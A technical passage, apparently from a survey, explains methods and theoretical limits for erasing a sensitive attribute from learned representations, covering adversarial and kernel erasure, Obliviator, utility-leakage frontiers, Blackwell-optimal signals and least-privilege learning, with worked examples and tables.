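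This problem is neither convex nor differentiable, but it has an exact solution. Rescale X so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and let c_Y and c_A be its covariances with Y and A. The learner forms the matrix

B = λ c_A c_Aᵀ − (1 − λ) c_Y c_Yᵀ

and keeps only the eigenvectors of B with negative eigenvalues. These are the directions that help with Y more than they help with A, given the weight λ.

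In the two-bit example, with each bit coded as 1 or −1 and λ = 1/2, the solution is a single number, Z = 3Y − A. A linear model can use Z to explain 90% of the variance in Y and 10% of the variance in A, compared with 100% and 36% if Y alone were released. But Z is optimal only against the linear extractor in the game. It takes a different value (2, 4, −4 or −2) for each combination of Y and A, so an extractor that looks up the value in a table recovers A every time.

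*Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers* (Sadeghi, Wang and Boddeti, 2021) extended the idea to deep encoders. Its extractor uses *kernel ridge regression*, which predicts A from weighted similarities between a new example and known ones. A suitable measure of similarity, called the *kernel*, lets the method fit complicated curves. For any batch of data, a formula gives the extractor's best response, and the encoder is trained using the gradient of that formula. This turns the minimax problem into an ordinary minimisation and removes the need to train a proxy extractor alongside the encoder, though the encoder may still settle in a local optimum.

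They also prove that if a learner finds the best encoder against exact opponents, no encoder trained against weaker opponents can leave the best extractor with a higher error and also the best predictor with a lower one. Such an encoder would have a lower total loss in the exact problem, so the first encoder could not have been the best. In their test on credit records, always guessing the more common age group was right 81% of the time. After ordinary adversarial training, fresh extractors identified the age group 87% of the time, the same as from the raw data. After training against the kernel extractor, they identified it 80% of the time, and accuracy on creditworthiness was almost the same.

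But a best response within one class of extractors does not protect against other classes. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) showed this by trying to erase gender from word vectors. A kernel implicitly maps each vector to a longer list of features, such as all the products of pairs of coordinates. They played the linear erasure game on those features, deleted one direction, and trained a network to make the corresponding change to the original vectors. Before the edit, every kind of extractor they tried identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time.

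After the edit, the accuracy of an extractor with the same kernel and settings fell sharply, to an average of 59% for polynomial kernels and 69% for Gaussian ones. But a polynomial extractor with different settings reached 98%, and a neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel the learner had used. Combining several kernels gave no better protection. Deleting a direction blocks extractors that are linear in one set of features, but changing the kernel or its settings changes those features.

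### Certified representations

Certified methods put an upper limit on what any extractor can do, including ones nobody has trained. The best extractor's accuracy depends on how likely each Z is for each value of A, and for an ordinary neural encoder these probabilities are unknown. Certified methods restrict the encoder so that they can be calculated or bounded.

Fair Normalizing Flows (2021) uses a separate invertible network for each value of A, so the distribution of Z can be computed from the distribution of X. The learner needs a good statistical model of X for each group, and the certificate is only as reliable as that model. The encoder also needs the value of A for every person whose data it processes.

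FARE, from 2022, sorts people into a limited number of cells with a decision tree and releases only the cell. The extractor's best strategy is then to guess the more common value of A in each cell. Suppose there are two equally large cells, and A is 1 for 55% of the people in one and 45% in the other. No extractor that sees only the cell can be right more than 55% of the time. The learner can estimate these shares by counting, with a margin for sampling error. But everyone in a cell looks the same, so the release is little use for a task that depends on differences within cells.

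### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, gives up the certificate in exchange for a flexible encoder. It has no proxy either. Its loss includes a direct measure of dependence between Z and A, the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC), which compares examples in pairs. One kernel scores how similar two examples are in Z, and another scores how similar they are in A. After centring both sets of scores by subtracting averages, HSIC is the average product over all pairs:

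HSIC = (1/n²) Σ K(i, j) L(i, j)

K and L are the centred scores for Z and A. The result is high when examples close together in Z tend to share the same A.

The XOR case from the previous section shows why the kernel matters. Let L be 1 for two points with the same A and 0 otherwise, before centring. If K is the ordinary dot product, then for two points with the same A, K is 2 if they are identical and −2 if they are opposite. These values cancel, so HSIC is zero. If K is the square of the dot product, it is 4 for both kinds of pair and 0 for pairs with different values of A, so HSIC is 1. The squared kernel detects a signal that every linear method misses. With a rich enough kernel, such as the Gaussian, HSIC is zero only if Z and A are independent, in which case no extractor can succeed.

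Obliviator works in rounds of two steps. In the first step, it trains a small encoder to minimise

HSIC(Z, A) − τ₁ HSIC(Z, Y) − τ₂ HSIC(Z, X) − τ₃ HSIC(Z, X′)

where X is the original vector, X′ is the input to the current round, and the weights τ set how much each kind of information matters. If labels for Y are not available, the learner drops that term and relies on X and X′ to preserve what is useful. They help even when Y is available, because HSIC adds up many separate patterns of dependence and the encoder tends to sacrifice the weak ones. A pattern that is weak when measured against Y may be stronger when measured against X.

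In the second step, Obliviator finds functions of Z that covary strongly with Y, X and X′ but have zero covariance with every function of A that the kernel allows. This is an eigenvalue problem, so it has an exact solution. The values of these functions become X′ for the next round. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single encoder without this step or the repeated rounds, it stalled before fully removing gender from biographies, even with four layers.

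They tested each round's output with ten fresh extractors (seven support vector machines and three neural networks) and reported the highest accuracy. Obliviator brought that accuracy close to chance on all three datasets: the biographies and two sets of tweets with race as the sensitive attribute. When they started from a version of BERT already tuned to the target task, the best earlier method still left extractors 12 to 14 percentage points above chance. The earlier methods included a descendant of Edwards and Storkey's adversarial training and several kernel methods. In these tests, Obliviator therefore solves the problem that Ravfogel and colleagues called open in 2022.

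This evidence is stronger than the failure of a single extractor, but it still gives only a lower bound on leakage. HSIC guarantees independence only when it is exactly zero for the true distribution, and Obliviator minimises an estimate computed from a finite sample with an approximate kernel. Akbari and colleagues acknowledge that a theoretical guarantee remains an open problem. Still, by the end of erasure, a network with five hidden layers could barely beat chance even on the biographies it had trained on, which suggests that the two groups really overlap in Z.

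Because Obliviator removes A gradually, the learner can record accuracy on Y at each stage. With BERT tuned to predict professions, extractors could still identify gender about 60% of the time when accuracy on professions was around 85%. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.7% of the time. The last few percentage points of accuracy on gender took by far the longest to remove. When Obliviator used the profession labels, it took 43 seconds on one graphics processor to reduce accuracy on gender from 99.4% to 70%, and more than an hour and a half to reduce it from 63% to chance.

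The loss of usefulness depends heavily on how Y and A are related in the data. Akbari and colleagues varied this relationship in a set of tweets by changing the share of happy tweets that came from one racial group and the share of sad tweets that came from the other. They erased race without using the sentiment labels.

| Extractor's accuracy on race | Sentiment accuracy, 50% share | 60% share | 70% share | 80% share |
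| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

When sentiment and race were unrelated, hiding race lowered sentiment accuracy by less than one point. At a share of 80%, it lowered sentiment accuracy by more than 14 points, leaving it not far above chance.

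How much profession accuracy is lost in erasing gender also depends on which model computed the vectors. Akbari and colleagues erased gender from four language models' representations of biographies. GPT-2 and BERT had nearly the same profession accuracy at each level of gender leakage, while Llama-3.2-1B, a more capable model, kept more. When Obliviator could use the profession labels, DeepSeek-LLM-7B did best, losing only a little accuracy by the time gender prediction fell to chance. Akbari and colleagues explain these results by *disentanglement*, in which more capable models represent gender and profession more separately, so removing one does less damage to the other.

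The explanation is plausible, but the paper does not measure disentanglement independently of the curves it is supposed to explain. The comparison covers one dataset and four models, all small by the standards of 2026, and the two models that did better also produce much longer vectors. It does show that erasure can reduce performance by different amounts in different models given the same biographies. Some of the loss measured on BERT therefore came from BERT itself rather than from any real link between gender and profession.

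## Tradeoff curves between usefulness and leakage

To separate accuracy lost to a poor encoder from accuracy lost to a real link between A and Y, we need to know how well the best possible encoder would do. A *tradeoff curve*, or frontier, gives the best usefulness possible at each level of leakage. We can derive it exactly for the two-bit example.

### The frontier of the two-bit example

Y and A are fair bits that agree 80% of the time, and the learner sees both. It releases Z, which may be partly random. Let t be the *total variation distance* between the distributions of Z when A = 0 and when A = 1. This is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Because A is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the extractor's best guess of A is right with probability (1 + t)/2.

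Consider an honest analyst who predicts Y from Z. The prediction depends only on Z, so the probability of predicting 1 differs between the two groups by at most t. But Y is 1 in 80% of cases when A = 1 and in 20% when A = 0, a difference of 0.6. The gaps between the analyst's rate of predicting 1 and the true rate of Y = 1 in each group must therefore add up to at least 0.6 − t. Each group's error rate is at least as large as its gap, so the two error rates also add up to at least 0.6 − t. The groups are equally large, so the overall error rate is at least (0.6 − t)/2.

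In terms of accuracy, the frontier is

best accuracy on Y = extractor's accuracy on A + 0.2

as the extractor's accuracy runs from 50% to 80%. The learner can reach every point on this line. It releases Y unchanged when Y and A differ, and flips Y with probability q when they agree. At q = 0 this is the release of Y alone, with accuracies of 100% and 80%. At q = 3/8, the released bit is 1 half the time in both groups, so the extractor is reduced to a coin flip, and the bit still equals Y 70% of the time.

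Plain noise does much worse. If the learner flips Y with the same probability e in every case, accuracy on Y is 1 − e and the extractor's accuracy is 0.8 − 0.6e. Lowering the extractor's accuracy by one percentage point therefore lowers accuracy on Y by 1.67 points, compared with one point on the frontier.

| Extractor's accuracy on A | Best possible accuracy on Y | Accuracy on Y with plain noise |
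| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 70% | 90% | 83% |
| 60% | 80% | 67% |
| 50% | 70% | 50% |

The difference comes from the cases where Y and A disagree. In those cases an extractor who guesses that A equals Y is wrong, so flipping Y makes the release less accurate and also helps the extractor.

The learner needs access to A to avoid those flips. If it has only Y, then t is always 0.6 times the distance between the distributions of Z for Y = 0 and Y = 1, and it can do no better than plain noise. Deleting the sensitive column before training therefore makes the tradeoff worse.

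Zhao and colleagues found a similar contrast on census records and photographs of faces. Two methods based on differential privacy either added so much noise that they hid Y along with A, or so little that they hid neither. Encoders trained against an extractor lost less accuracy for the protection they gave. The comparison is a little unfair to differential privacy, which isn't designed to hide one chosen attribute.

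### Bounds on the errors in each group

The argument for the two-bit frontier works for any binary Y and A. Let Δ be the difference between how often Y is 1 in the two groups. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that if a prediction of Y is independent of A, then

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ Δ

where Err₀ and Err₁ are the error rates when A = 0 and A = 1. If the extractor has an advantage of t, the same steps give a bound of Δ − t. The bound holds for every encoder and every predictor, and at least one group must have an error rate of Δ/2 or more.

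The more strongly Y depends on A, the more accuracy the analyst loses by hiding A. If Y and A are independent, Δ is 0 and hiding A need not reduce accuracy. If Y equals A, Δ is 1 and the analyst can do no better than predict the same value for everyone, which is always right for one group and always wrong for the other.

The bound gives both groups equal weight, whatever their sizes. Suppose that Y is 1 for 20% of a majority and 80% of a minority, and that the minority is 5% of the population. The learner can release Y unchanged for the majority and change three-quarters of the minority's ones to zeros. Both groups then have the same rate of ones, and overall accuracy is 97%, but the released value is wrong for 60% of the minority. If the learner reported only overall accuracy, hiding A would seem to cause almost no loss of usefulness.

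Zhao and colleagues derived another version using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, D_JS, which is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. Here it compares the distributions of Y in the two groups. If the extractor's advantage t is at most D_JS, then

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ ½ (√D_JS − √t)²

The proof has the same structure, because the square root of D_JS is also a distance and processing Z cannot increase it. In the two-bit example, D_JS is 0.28. With no leakage, the bound guarantees only that the average error is at least 7%, while the true minimum is 30%. It also gives no guarantee once t is above 0.28, although hiding A still increases the error until t reaches 0.6. Total variation gives the better bound for binary variables. The Jensen–Shannon version is more natural for a learner who measures leakage in bits, because when the groups are equally large,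 the divergence between their distributions of Z equals I(A; Z).

All of these losses in usefulness come from hiding A across the whole population. If the learner only has to hide A within each value of Y, as in the chest X-ray example, it can release Y in full.

### The feasible region of accuracy and invariance

In *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022) represent each possible encoder as a point on a plane, with coordinates I(Y; Z), the information Z keeps about the task, and I(A; Z), the leakage. They assume that X determines both Y and A, so any loss is due to the encoder and not to a poor input.

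The set of attainable points is convex. Given two encoders, the learner can toss a weighted coin to choose between them for each input and attach a label identifying the encoder used. This gives any weighted average of the two encoders' points.

Zhao, Dan and colleagues found two corners of this region exactly for binary Y and A. If Z keeps everything about Y, the leakage is at least I(A; Y). If Z is independent of A, the most it can keep about Y is

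H(Y) − Δ · H(A)

In the two-bit example, one corner has 1 bit of information about Y with 0.28 bits of leakage, and the other has 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 bits about Y with no leakage.

The flipped bit from the start of the section doesn't reach the second of these corners. With q = 3/8 it is independent of A and has the best possible accuracy, 70%, but it contains only 0.12 bits about Y. To reach 0.4 bits, the learner has to mark which cases are uncertain. It releases Y whenever Y and A differ and in a quarter of the cases where they agree, and it releases a question mark otherwise. Both groups then receive 0 in 20% of cases, 1 in 20% and the question mark in 60%. An analyst knows Y for certain 40% of the time and guesses otherwise, so accuracy is still 70%.

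Connecting the two corners with a straight line gives a test for bad encoders. An encoder is certainly suboptimal if

I(A; Z) / I(A; Y) + H(Y | Z) / (Δ · H(A)) > 1

For the flipped bit, the left side is 0 + 0.88/0.6 ≈ 1.47, so the test shows that another release is better. But an encoder can pass the test without being optimal, because the line is only an inner bound on what learners can achieve. If the learner raises the share of agreeing cases in which it releases Y from a quarter to five-eighths, Z carries 0.7 bits about Y and leaks 0.096 bits about A. Tossing a coin between the two corner encoders would leak 0.139 bits for the same 0.7 bits.

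The picture is complete when Y and A are numbers and both players are scored on squared error. Let ρ be the size of the correlation between Y and A, and let α be the share of A's variance that the extractor can explain from Z. For α between 0 and ρ², the largest share of Y's variance that an analyst can explain is

( √((1 − ρ²)(1 − α)) + ρ√α )²

This is always an upper bound. Zhao, Dan and colleagues prove that it is exact under a regularity condition that Gaussian features satisfy. With ρ = 0.6, the learner can keep 64% of Y's variance with no leakage, 73% if the extractor may explain 1% of A's variance, 90% if it may explain 10%, and 100% if it may explain 36%. Removing the last percentage point of leakage therefore loses 9 percentage points of Y's variance, far more than removing any other point.

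The release Z = 3Y − A from the previous section lies on this curve, at 90% usefulness and 10% leakage. In the two-bit example, a nonlinear extractor could recover A from Z. But when Y and A are jointly Gaussian, the best prediction of A from Z is linear, so a nonlinear extractor can't do better than a linear one.

### Estimating the curve from data

Learners rarely know the joint distribution of their data, so they have to estimate the curve. Sadeghi, Dehdashtian and Boddeti (2021), in *On Characterizing the Trade-off in Invariant Representation Learning*, do this by extending the linear solution from the previous section to nonlinear encoders. They measure the dependence of Z on A by adding up squared covariances between each coordinate of Z and a full set of functions of A. They measure the dependence of Z on Y in the same way, and choose the encoder that maximises

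(1 − λ) Dep(Z, Y) − λ Dep(Z, A)

The coordinates of Z must be uncorrelated and have equal variance, up to a small correction for numerical stability. Otherwise the encoder could raise its score by scaling Z up or repeating a useful coordinate.

If the encoder's coordinates are functions of X built from a kernel, finding the best encoder is an eigenvalue problem with an exact solution. The learner keeps the functions whose eigenvalues are not negative, and their number is the best length for Z. The learner can then trace a tradeoff curve by varying λ between 0 and 1, without training a proxy extractor.

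The measure can miss some forms of dependence because it considers every function of A but only the plain coordinates of Z. In the XOR case, for example, it detects no dependence. Sadeghi and colleagues argue that this rarely happens in practice, because Z compresses a very large number of features into a few dimensions and such projections tend to be close to normally distributed. In their tests, the measure rose and fell with the other measures of dependence they used. This supports their argument, but only for four datasets, and the guarantee still depends on the assumption about Z's distribution.

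They compared their curve with encoders trained against neural extractors, which fell short of it. The clearest failure was on artificial data in which X revealed the size of part of the sensitive attribute A but not its sign. The best prediction there for an extractor scored on squared error is zero, so training against it doesn't push the encoder to remove anything, even though the square of the attribute is easy to predict. The adversarial encoders covered only a small part of the curve and never became independent of A.

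On 2018 census data from Washington and New York, where the task was to predict employment while hiding age, the kernelized encoder did considerably better, and the adversarial results varied widely from run to run. On photographs of celebrities, the older linear method did just as well. Networks trained by gradient descent to minimise HSIC also fell short of the curve. Since HSIC detects every kind of dependence, this suggests that they fell short at least partly because they were hard to train. For the census data and photographs, however, Sadeghi and colleagues measured how much the final prediction of Y varied with A, and an extractor who holds Z itself may find out more about A.

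They also removed age from the inputs in the Washington data. The tradeoff became slightly worse, as the two-bit example would suggest.

The curve is exact only for this measure and this kind of encoder. Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024), in *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, later found that it does not span the whole frontier. They distinguish two frontiers. The *label-space tradeoff* depends only on the joint distribution of Y and A, and no method can beat it. The *data-space tradeoff* is the best an encoder can do from the actual input X. Results between the two would be possible only with better data.

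In the previous section's experiment on tweets, sentiment and race at the 80% share had the same relationship as Y and A in the two-bit example, provided that happy and sad tweets were equally common. With the extractor at 55% accuracy, the label-space frontier allows 75% accuracy on sentiment, but accuracy after erasure with Obliviator was 57.8%. Accuracy was only 72.4% before any erasure, because the representations did not fully determine the sentiment. Obliviator also had no access to the sentiment labels. Only the data-space frontier could show how much of the drop from 72.4% to 57.8% was avoidable.

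Dehdashtian and colleagues estimated that frontier by training a feature extractor together with an exact solver like the one above. They then placed more than 1,000 publicly available pretrained models on the same plane, and most were far from the estimated frontier. A model well below the estimate can certainly be improved, and one that reaches it may be improvable too, because the estimate comes from a trained network that a better one could beat.

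### Releases with no fixed task

A company that shares representations of text may not know what its customers will predict from them. It still knows which A to hide, but it has no Y. A common choice is to measure usefulness by I(Z; X), the information that Z keeps about the whole input. The *privacy funnel* is the lowest leakage possible when Z must keep at least u bits about X. Calmon, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2017), in *Principal Inertia Components and Applications*, bound it from both sides:

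max(0, u − H(X | A)) ≤ lowest I(Z; A) ≤ u · I(A; X) / H(X)

For the upper bound, the learner releases X with probability u/H(X) and a blank otherwise. This scales usefulness and leakage down by the same factor. The lower bound follows from the chain A → X → Z, which gives

I(Z; X) = I(Z; A) + I(Z; X | A)

The last term cannot exceed H(X | A). Calmon and colleagues give examples in which each bound is attained.

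If the leakage is zero, the lower bound becomes I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A). *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) studies when a learner can attain this limit. For example, X might be one of eight equally likely words, four with A = 0 and four with A = 1. Naming a word takes 3 bits, and 2 bits of uncertainty remain once A is known. The learner pairs each word from one group with a word from the other and releases only the pair's label. The four labels are equally likely in both groups, so the label is independent of A and keeps 2 of the 3 bits.

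The paper assumes that X, Z and A each have finitely many values, and that X has more values than A. Language model representations are usually continuous, but the paper argues that a large finite set is a reasonable approximation for representations such as word vectors, since English has finitely many words. For a truly continuous X, H(X | A) is generally infinite, so the limit imposes no restriction.

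It also assumes that the groups have disjoint supports, so each value of X occurs with only one value of A. The inequality holds without this assumption, but the learner may then be unable to get near the limit. Suppose the learner in the two-bit example sees only Y. H(Y | A) is 0.72 bits, yet any Z independent of A is also independent of Y, so Z contains no useful information. *Bottleneck Problems* (2020) uses the term *perfect privacy* for the opposite case, where some Z contains information about X and none about A.

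The pairing works because the words in the two groups have the same probabilities, apart from their order. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* states that the limit is out of reach otherwise. That is true if Z may have only as many values as each group has words, but a learner who allows more values can still attain it. Suppose the words in one group each have probability 1/4 within the group, while those in the other have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The learner can use five labels with probabilities 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8:

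| Label | Probability in each group | Word in the even group | Word in the uneven group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/4 | first | first (1/2) |
| 2 | 1/4 | second | first (1/2) |
| 3 | 1/4 | third | second (1/4) |
| 4 | 1/8 | fourth | third (1/8) |
| 5 | 1/8 | fourth | fourth (1/8) |

When a word has two labels, the learner picks one with a fair coin toss. Each label is equally common in both groups, and anyone who knew the group could recover the word from its label. If the groups are equally large, Z therefore keeps the full H(X | A) = 1.875 bits. Z may keep less if it must also be short. *On Information Theoretic Fairness* (2024) gives upper and lower bounds on the task information Z can keep when it must be independent of A and can carry only a limited number of bits.

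On artificial data with matching groups, the perfect erasure method reached the limit. Linear methods such as LEACE kept a lot of information about X but leaked A, while nonlinear methods hid A but lost much of the information about X. The perfect erasure method was also used to remove religion from an OpenAI model's representations of online comments. It leaked less than its competitors and kept about as much of the original vectors as the nonlinear methods. But it had to estimate the probability of each representation in 3,072 dimensions, so the guarantee of zero leakage no longer applied. The leakage was also measured with a trained classifier, which can only give a lower bound.

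A more basic problem is that bits about X may be useless for the task. In the eight-word example, the learner could pair "king" with "queen" or with any other word in the opposite group, and would keep 2 bits either way. In the two-bit example, where X = (Y, A), H(X | A) is 0.72 bits. Both the release with question marks and the bit from the first section that records whether Y and A agree reach that limit, though they are very different.

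| Release, all independent of A | Information about X | Information about Y | Best accuracy on Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Y, flipped in 3/8 of the cases where it agrees with A | 0.24 bits | 0.12 bits | 70% |
| Y or a question mark | 0.72 bits | 0.40 bits | 70% |
| Whether Y and A agree | 0.72 bits | 0 bits | 50% |

The agreement bit scores as high on the funnel's measure as any perfectly erased release can, but it is useless for predicting Y. A learner with even a rough idea of the likely tasks should therefore use that idea to choose among the releases that attain the limit.

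### The most informative signal

Economists use *Blackwell's order* to rank signals without choosing a single measure of usefulness. One signal dominates another if every decision-maker does at least as well with the first, whatever the available actions and their payoffs. Equivalently, someone who has the dominant signal can produce the other by adding noise.

The release with question marks dominates the flipped bit. Replacing each question mark with a coin flip produces a bit that equals Y 70% of the time, but nobody can turn that bit back into the original release. Both releases give the same accuracy, but some decision-makers would value them very differently. Suppose Y = 1 means an applicant will repay a loan, and a lender gains 1 from each good loan and loses 4 from each bad one. With the flipped bit, the lender is never more than 70% sure of repayment, so it lends to nobody. With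 the question-mark release, it can lend to the 20% of applicants who are certain to repay.

He, Sandomirskiy and Tamuz (2021), in *Private Private Information*, prove that when Y is binary, there is always one signal independent of A that dominates all the others. To construct it, the learner calculates p, the probability that Y = 1 given the person's A. It then draws a number uniformly at random, between 1 − p and 1 if Y = 1, and between 0 and 1 − p if Y = 0. Whatever A is, the number is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so it is independent of A.

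In the two-bit example, p is 0.8 when A = 1 and 0.2 when A = 0. A number above 0.8 occurs only when Y = 1, and a number below 0.2 only when Y = 0. If the number is between 0.2 and 0.8, Y equals A, so an analyst who doesn't know A learns nothing. This is the release with question marks. If Y and A agree with probability r ≥ 1/2, the release reveals Y with probability 2(1 − r).

When Y has two values, the best signal is the same for every use, so the learner does not need to know what the analyst will do with it. This stops being true when Y has three or more values. He, Sandomirskiy and Tamuz give an example with infinitely many optimal signals, none of which dominates the others, so the learner has to know the intended use to choose among them. They also assume that the learner knows Y exactly and knows p.

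They prove that I(Y; A) + I(Y; Z) ≤ H(Y) for any Z independent of A, so the more information A carries about Y, the less Z can carry. The sum is strictly less than H(Y) whenever A reveals something about Y but not everything. In the two-bit example, the sum is 0.28 + 0.40 = 0.68 bits, while H(Y) is 1 bit.

The protection can fail if the extractor later finds out Y. A question mark, which 60% of people get, reveals A with certainty when combined with Y. The extractor's information about A rises from 0.28 bits with Y alone to 0.6 bits with Y and Z, although its average accuracy stays at 80%.

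Strack and Yang (2024) characterise every signal independent of A, not just the best ones for predicting Y. As Xu and Zhao (2025) explain in *Privacy-Constrained Signals*, every such signal can be made by reordering a *quantile signal* and adding noise. For example, a learner who wants to reveal income but hide gender can release each person's income rank among people of the same gender. Every rank is equally common in both groups, so a person's rank reveals nothing about their gender. The learner can also rank one group from lowest to highest income and the other from highest to lowest.

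This freedom explains the last two rows of the table above. The learner gets the release with question marks if it ranks Y = 0 before Y = 1 in both groups, and the agreement bit if it reverses the order in one group. Neither release dominates the other as a signal about the whole of X, but the choice of order strongly affects how much the release reveals about Y.

### Allowing some leakage

*Privacy-Constrained Signals* extends this theory to learners that may reveal a limited amount about A. Xu and Zhao prove that every undominated signal is equivalent to a disclosure in two stages. The learner first reveals the permitted information about A and as little else as possible, because the second stage cannot remove information. It then uses Strack and Yang's construction to add a signal that is independent of A given what it has already revealed.

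The learner may have many ways to carry out the first stage. Suppose the learner in the two-bit example is allowed to let the extractor reach 65% accuracy. The learner could begin with a noisy copy of A that is right 65% of the time. The best second stage then brings accuracy on Y to 79%. It could instead begin with Y, flipped in 3/16 of the cases where Y agrees with A. This bit also matches A 65% of the time, but accuracy on Y is now 85%, the highest the two-bit frontier allows. Both routes lead to undominated signals about X, so a learner who cares about Y still has to choose between them.

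The limits so far in this section restrict leakage only on average. *Privacy Structure and Blackwell Frontier* (Xu and Zhao, 2025) studies stricter rules, including differential privacy, that limit what the extractor may learn from each release. Under these rules, no release may change the odds between two protected values of A by more than a factor of e^ε.

Xu and Zhao prove that a signal about A is undominated exactly when it always moves the extractor's belief to an extreme point of the permitted set, meaning a belief that is not an average of other permitted beliefs. If A is a fair bit and e^ε is 3, the permitted beliefs run from 25% to 75%, and an undominated signal always leaves the extractor's belief at 25% or 75%. A signal that sometimes leaves it at 60% reveals less about A than the leakage limit permits.

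The result also shows that the bound depends on which pairs of values the rule protects. If the rule covers every pair, no odds can shift by more than a factor of e^ε. Differential privacy covers only pairs of records that differ in one component, so the odds between two records that differ in all K components can shift by a factor of up to e^(Kε), which is 81 when e^ε = 3 and K = 4.

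## Why unnamed secrets cannot all be protected

The limits in the last section all assume that the learner has named A. Naming A is hard for a company that receives processed photographs from its users, because a photograph contains many facts about a person and nobody knows which of them someone will later look for. Several papers therefore proposed the broader goal of a representation that contains only what the task needs. This goal is called *least-privilege learning*, after the computer security rule that every program should run with the fewest permissions it needs. Stadler and colleagues formally defined it in 2024 and proved that, for many tasks, no useful representation can fully achieve it.

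*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) later used the phrase in a second sense, for limiting how much of a language model's internal computation each request can reach rather than what a reader can infer.

### Every attribute except the task

Here the extractor picks the attribute S, as in the definition of maximal leakage. Its gain on S, also from that definition, is the log of the ratio of the best chance of guessing S with Z to the best chance without Z.

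A representation Z satisfies *unconditional least privilege* with parameter γ if this gain is at most γ bits for every attribute S other than the task Y. With γ = 1, no such attribute may become more than twice as easy to guess. Stadler and colleagues measure usefulness either by the mutual information between Y and Z or by the same log ratio applied to Y.

Their Theorem 1 assumes that the variables take finitely many values and that every label is possible for every input. Under these assumptions, if Z contains more than γ bits of information about Y, the extractor's gain on some other attribute is also more than γ.

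The largest gain over all attributes, including Y, is the maximal leakage from X to Z, which is never smaller than the information about Y. Leaving out Y does not lower this maximum, because the ticket attribute from the section on the extractor's strength reaches it. The ticket attribute cannot be Y, since each ticket belongs to a single input, while a label, by assumption, can occur with any input.

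The theorem is less impressive than it looks, as Stadler and colleagues acknowledge, because S can be almost the same as Y. If Y is whether the person in a photograph is smiling, S could be the same label with the answer reversed for one photograph. Anyone who learns Y can guess S nearly as well.

### What the label gives away

A user who wants the service has to let the provider learn Y and whatever can be inferred from it. Stadler and colleagues call this the *fundamental leakage* of the task. For an attribute S, it is the accuracy of the best guess of S from Y alone. In the two-bit example, the fundamental leakage about A is 80%. In the photographs they studied, the labels "attractive" and "male" had a correlation of −0.31, so a service that learned only the first could guess the second slightly better than it could without it. People who agreed to share one label might not expect to reveal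 information about the other.

The revised definition compares the extractor with someone who already knows the label. Z satisfies *least privilege* with parameter γ if, for every S that depends on X and Y,

log₂ (best chance of guessing S from Z and Y / best chance of guessing S from Y alone) ≤ γ

Theorem 2 has the same premise as Theorem 1 and reaches the same limit. If Z contains more than γ bits of information about Y, the learner cannot keep the gain at or below γ for every attribute. The theorem does not identify which attribute's gain exceeds γ, and that attribute need not be sensitive.

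It may seem odd that allowing for Y makes no difference. The largest gain under the revised definition is

log₂ max_y Σ_z max_x P(z|x)

where x runs over the inputs that can occur with label y. The formula for ordinary maximal leakage is the same except that x runs over all inputs. If every label is possible for every input, these are the same inputs, so knowing Y does not reduce the maximum at all.

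### When labels are certain, or nearly certain

In the two-bit example, X = (Y, A), so each input has only one possible label and Theorem 2 does not apply. The learner can release Z = Y, which carries a full bit of task information. Someone who already knows Y gains nothing from Z, so this is perfect least privilege (γ = 0). But the extractor still guesses A correctly 80% of the time, because least privilege permits all of the fundamental leakage. Releasing Y gives perfect least privilege whenever Y is a function of X.

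Stadler and colleagues consider their premise realistic because people mislabel data and disagree about matters such as whether a face is smiling. That seems right for many tasks. However, the premise depends only on which labels are possible, not on how likely they are, so a tiny amount of noise is enough for the theorem to apply.

Suppose X is a fair bit, Y is a copy of X that is occasionally wrong, and the learner releases X.

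| How often the label is wrong | Information about Y (best guess) | Largest gain beyond Y, in bits | Largest gain beyond Y, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| One time in a million | just under 1 bit | 1 | 0.0001 |
| One time in ten | 0.85 bits | 1 | 10 |

With one error in a million, the largest gain rises from 0 to 1 bit. This gain comes from a ticket that the extractor could guess from Y one time in a million and can now guess two times in a million. No greater harm is possible, because someone who knows Y already knows X in all but one case in a million. So the theorem holds, but the release is about as private as releasing Y. With one error in ten, the extractor's chance of guessing the worst ticket rises from 10% to 20%, while its accuracy on X rises from 90% to 100%, a gain of only 0.15 bits.

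### Contrived attributes and real ones

A leaked ticket number is unlikely to harm anyone. Stadler and colleagues' experiments are important because they test for leaks of information about attributes that people might care about.

The experiment used 13,143 photographs of faces and 12 labels, such as smiling, pale skin and heavy makeup. Each label served in turn as the task and as the extractor's target. The learner trained a neural network on the task and released its last layer as Z. The extractor trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on a separate fifth of the photographs, and saw both Z and the true task label. For every task, the extractor's gain on at least one target label was larger than the network's gain on the task. For example, a network trained to recognise smiling helped reveal whether the person was white, and one trained to recognise oval faces revealed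 a lot about gender.

Stadler and colleagues then used gradient reversal to hide whichever attribute had leaked most. Leakage about that attribute fell, but leakage about another always exceeded the task gain. They found the same pattern in hospital records and in the gradients that users share when they train a model together. On census data, where the task was to predict income, they used the method that maximises the entropy of a proxy's predictions. The extractor's gain still exceeded the task gain for two of the four attributes they tested (age, education, race and sex).

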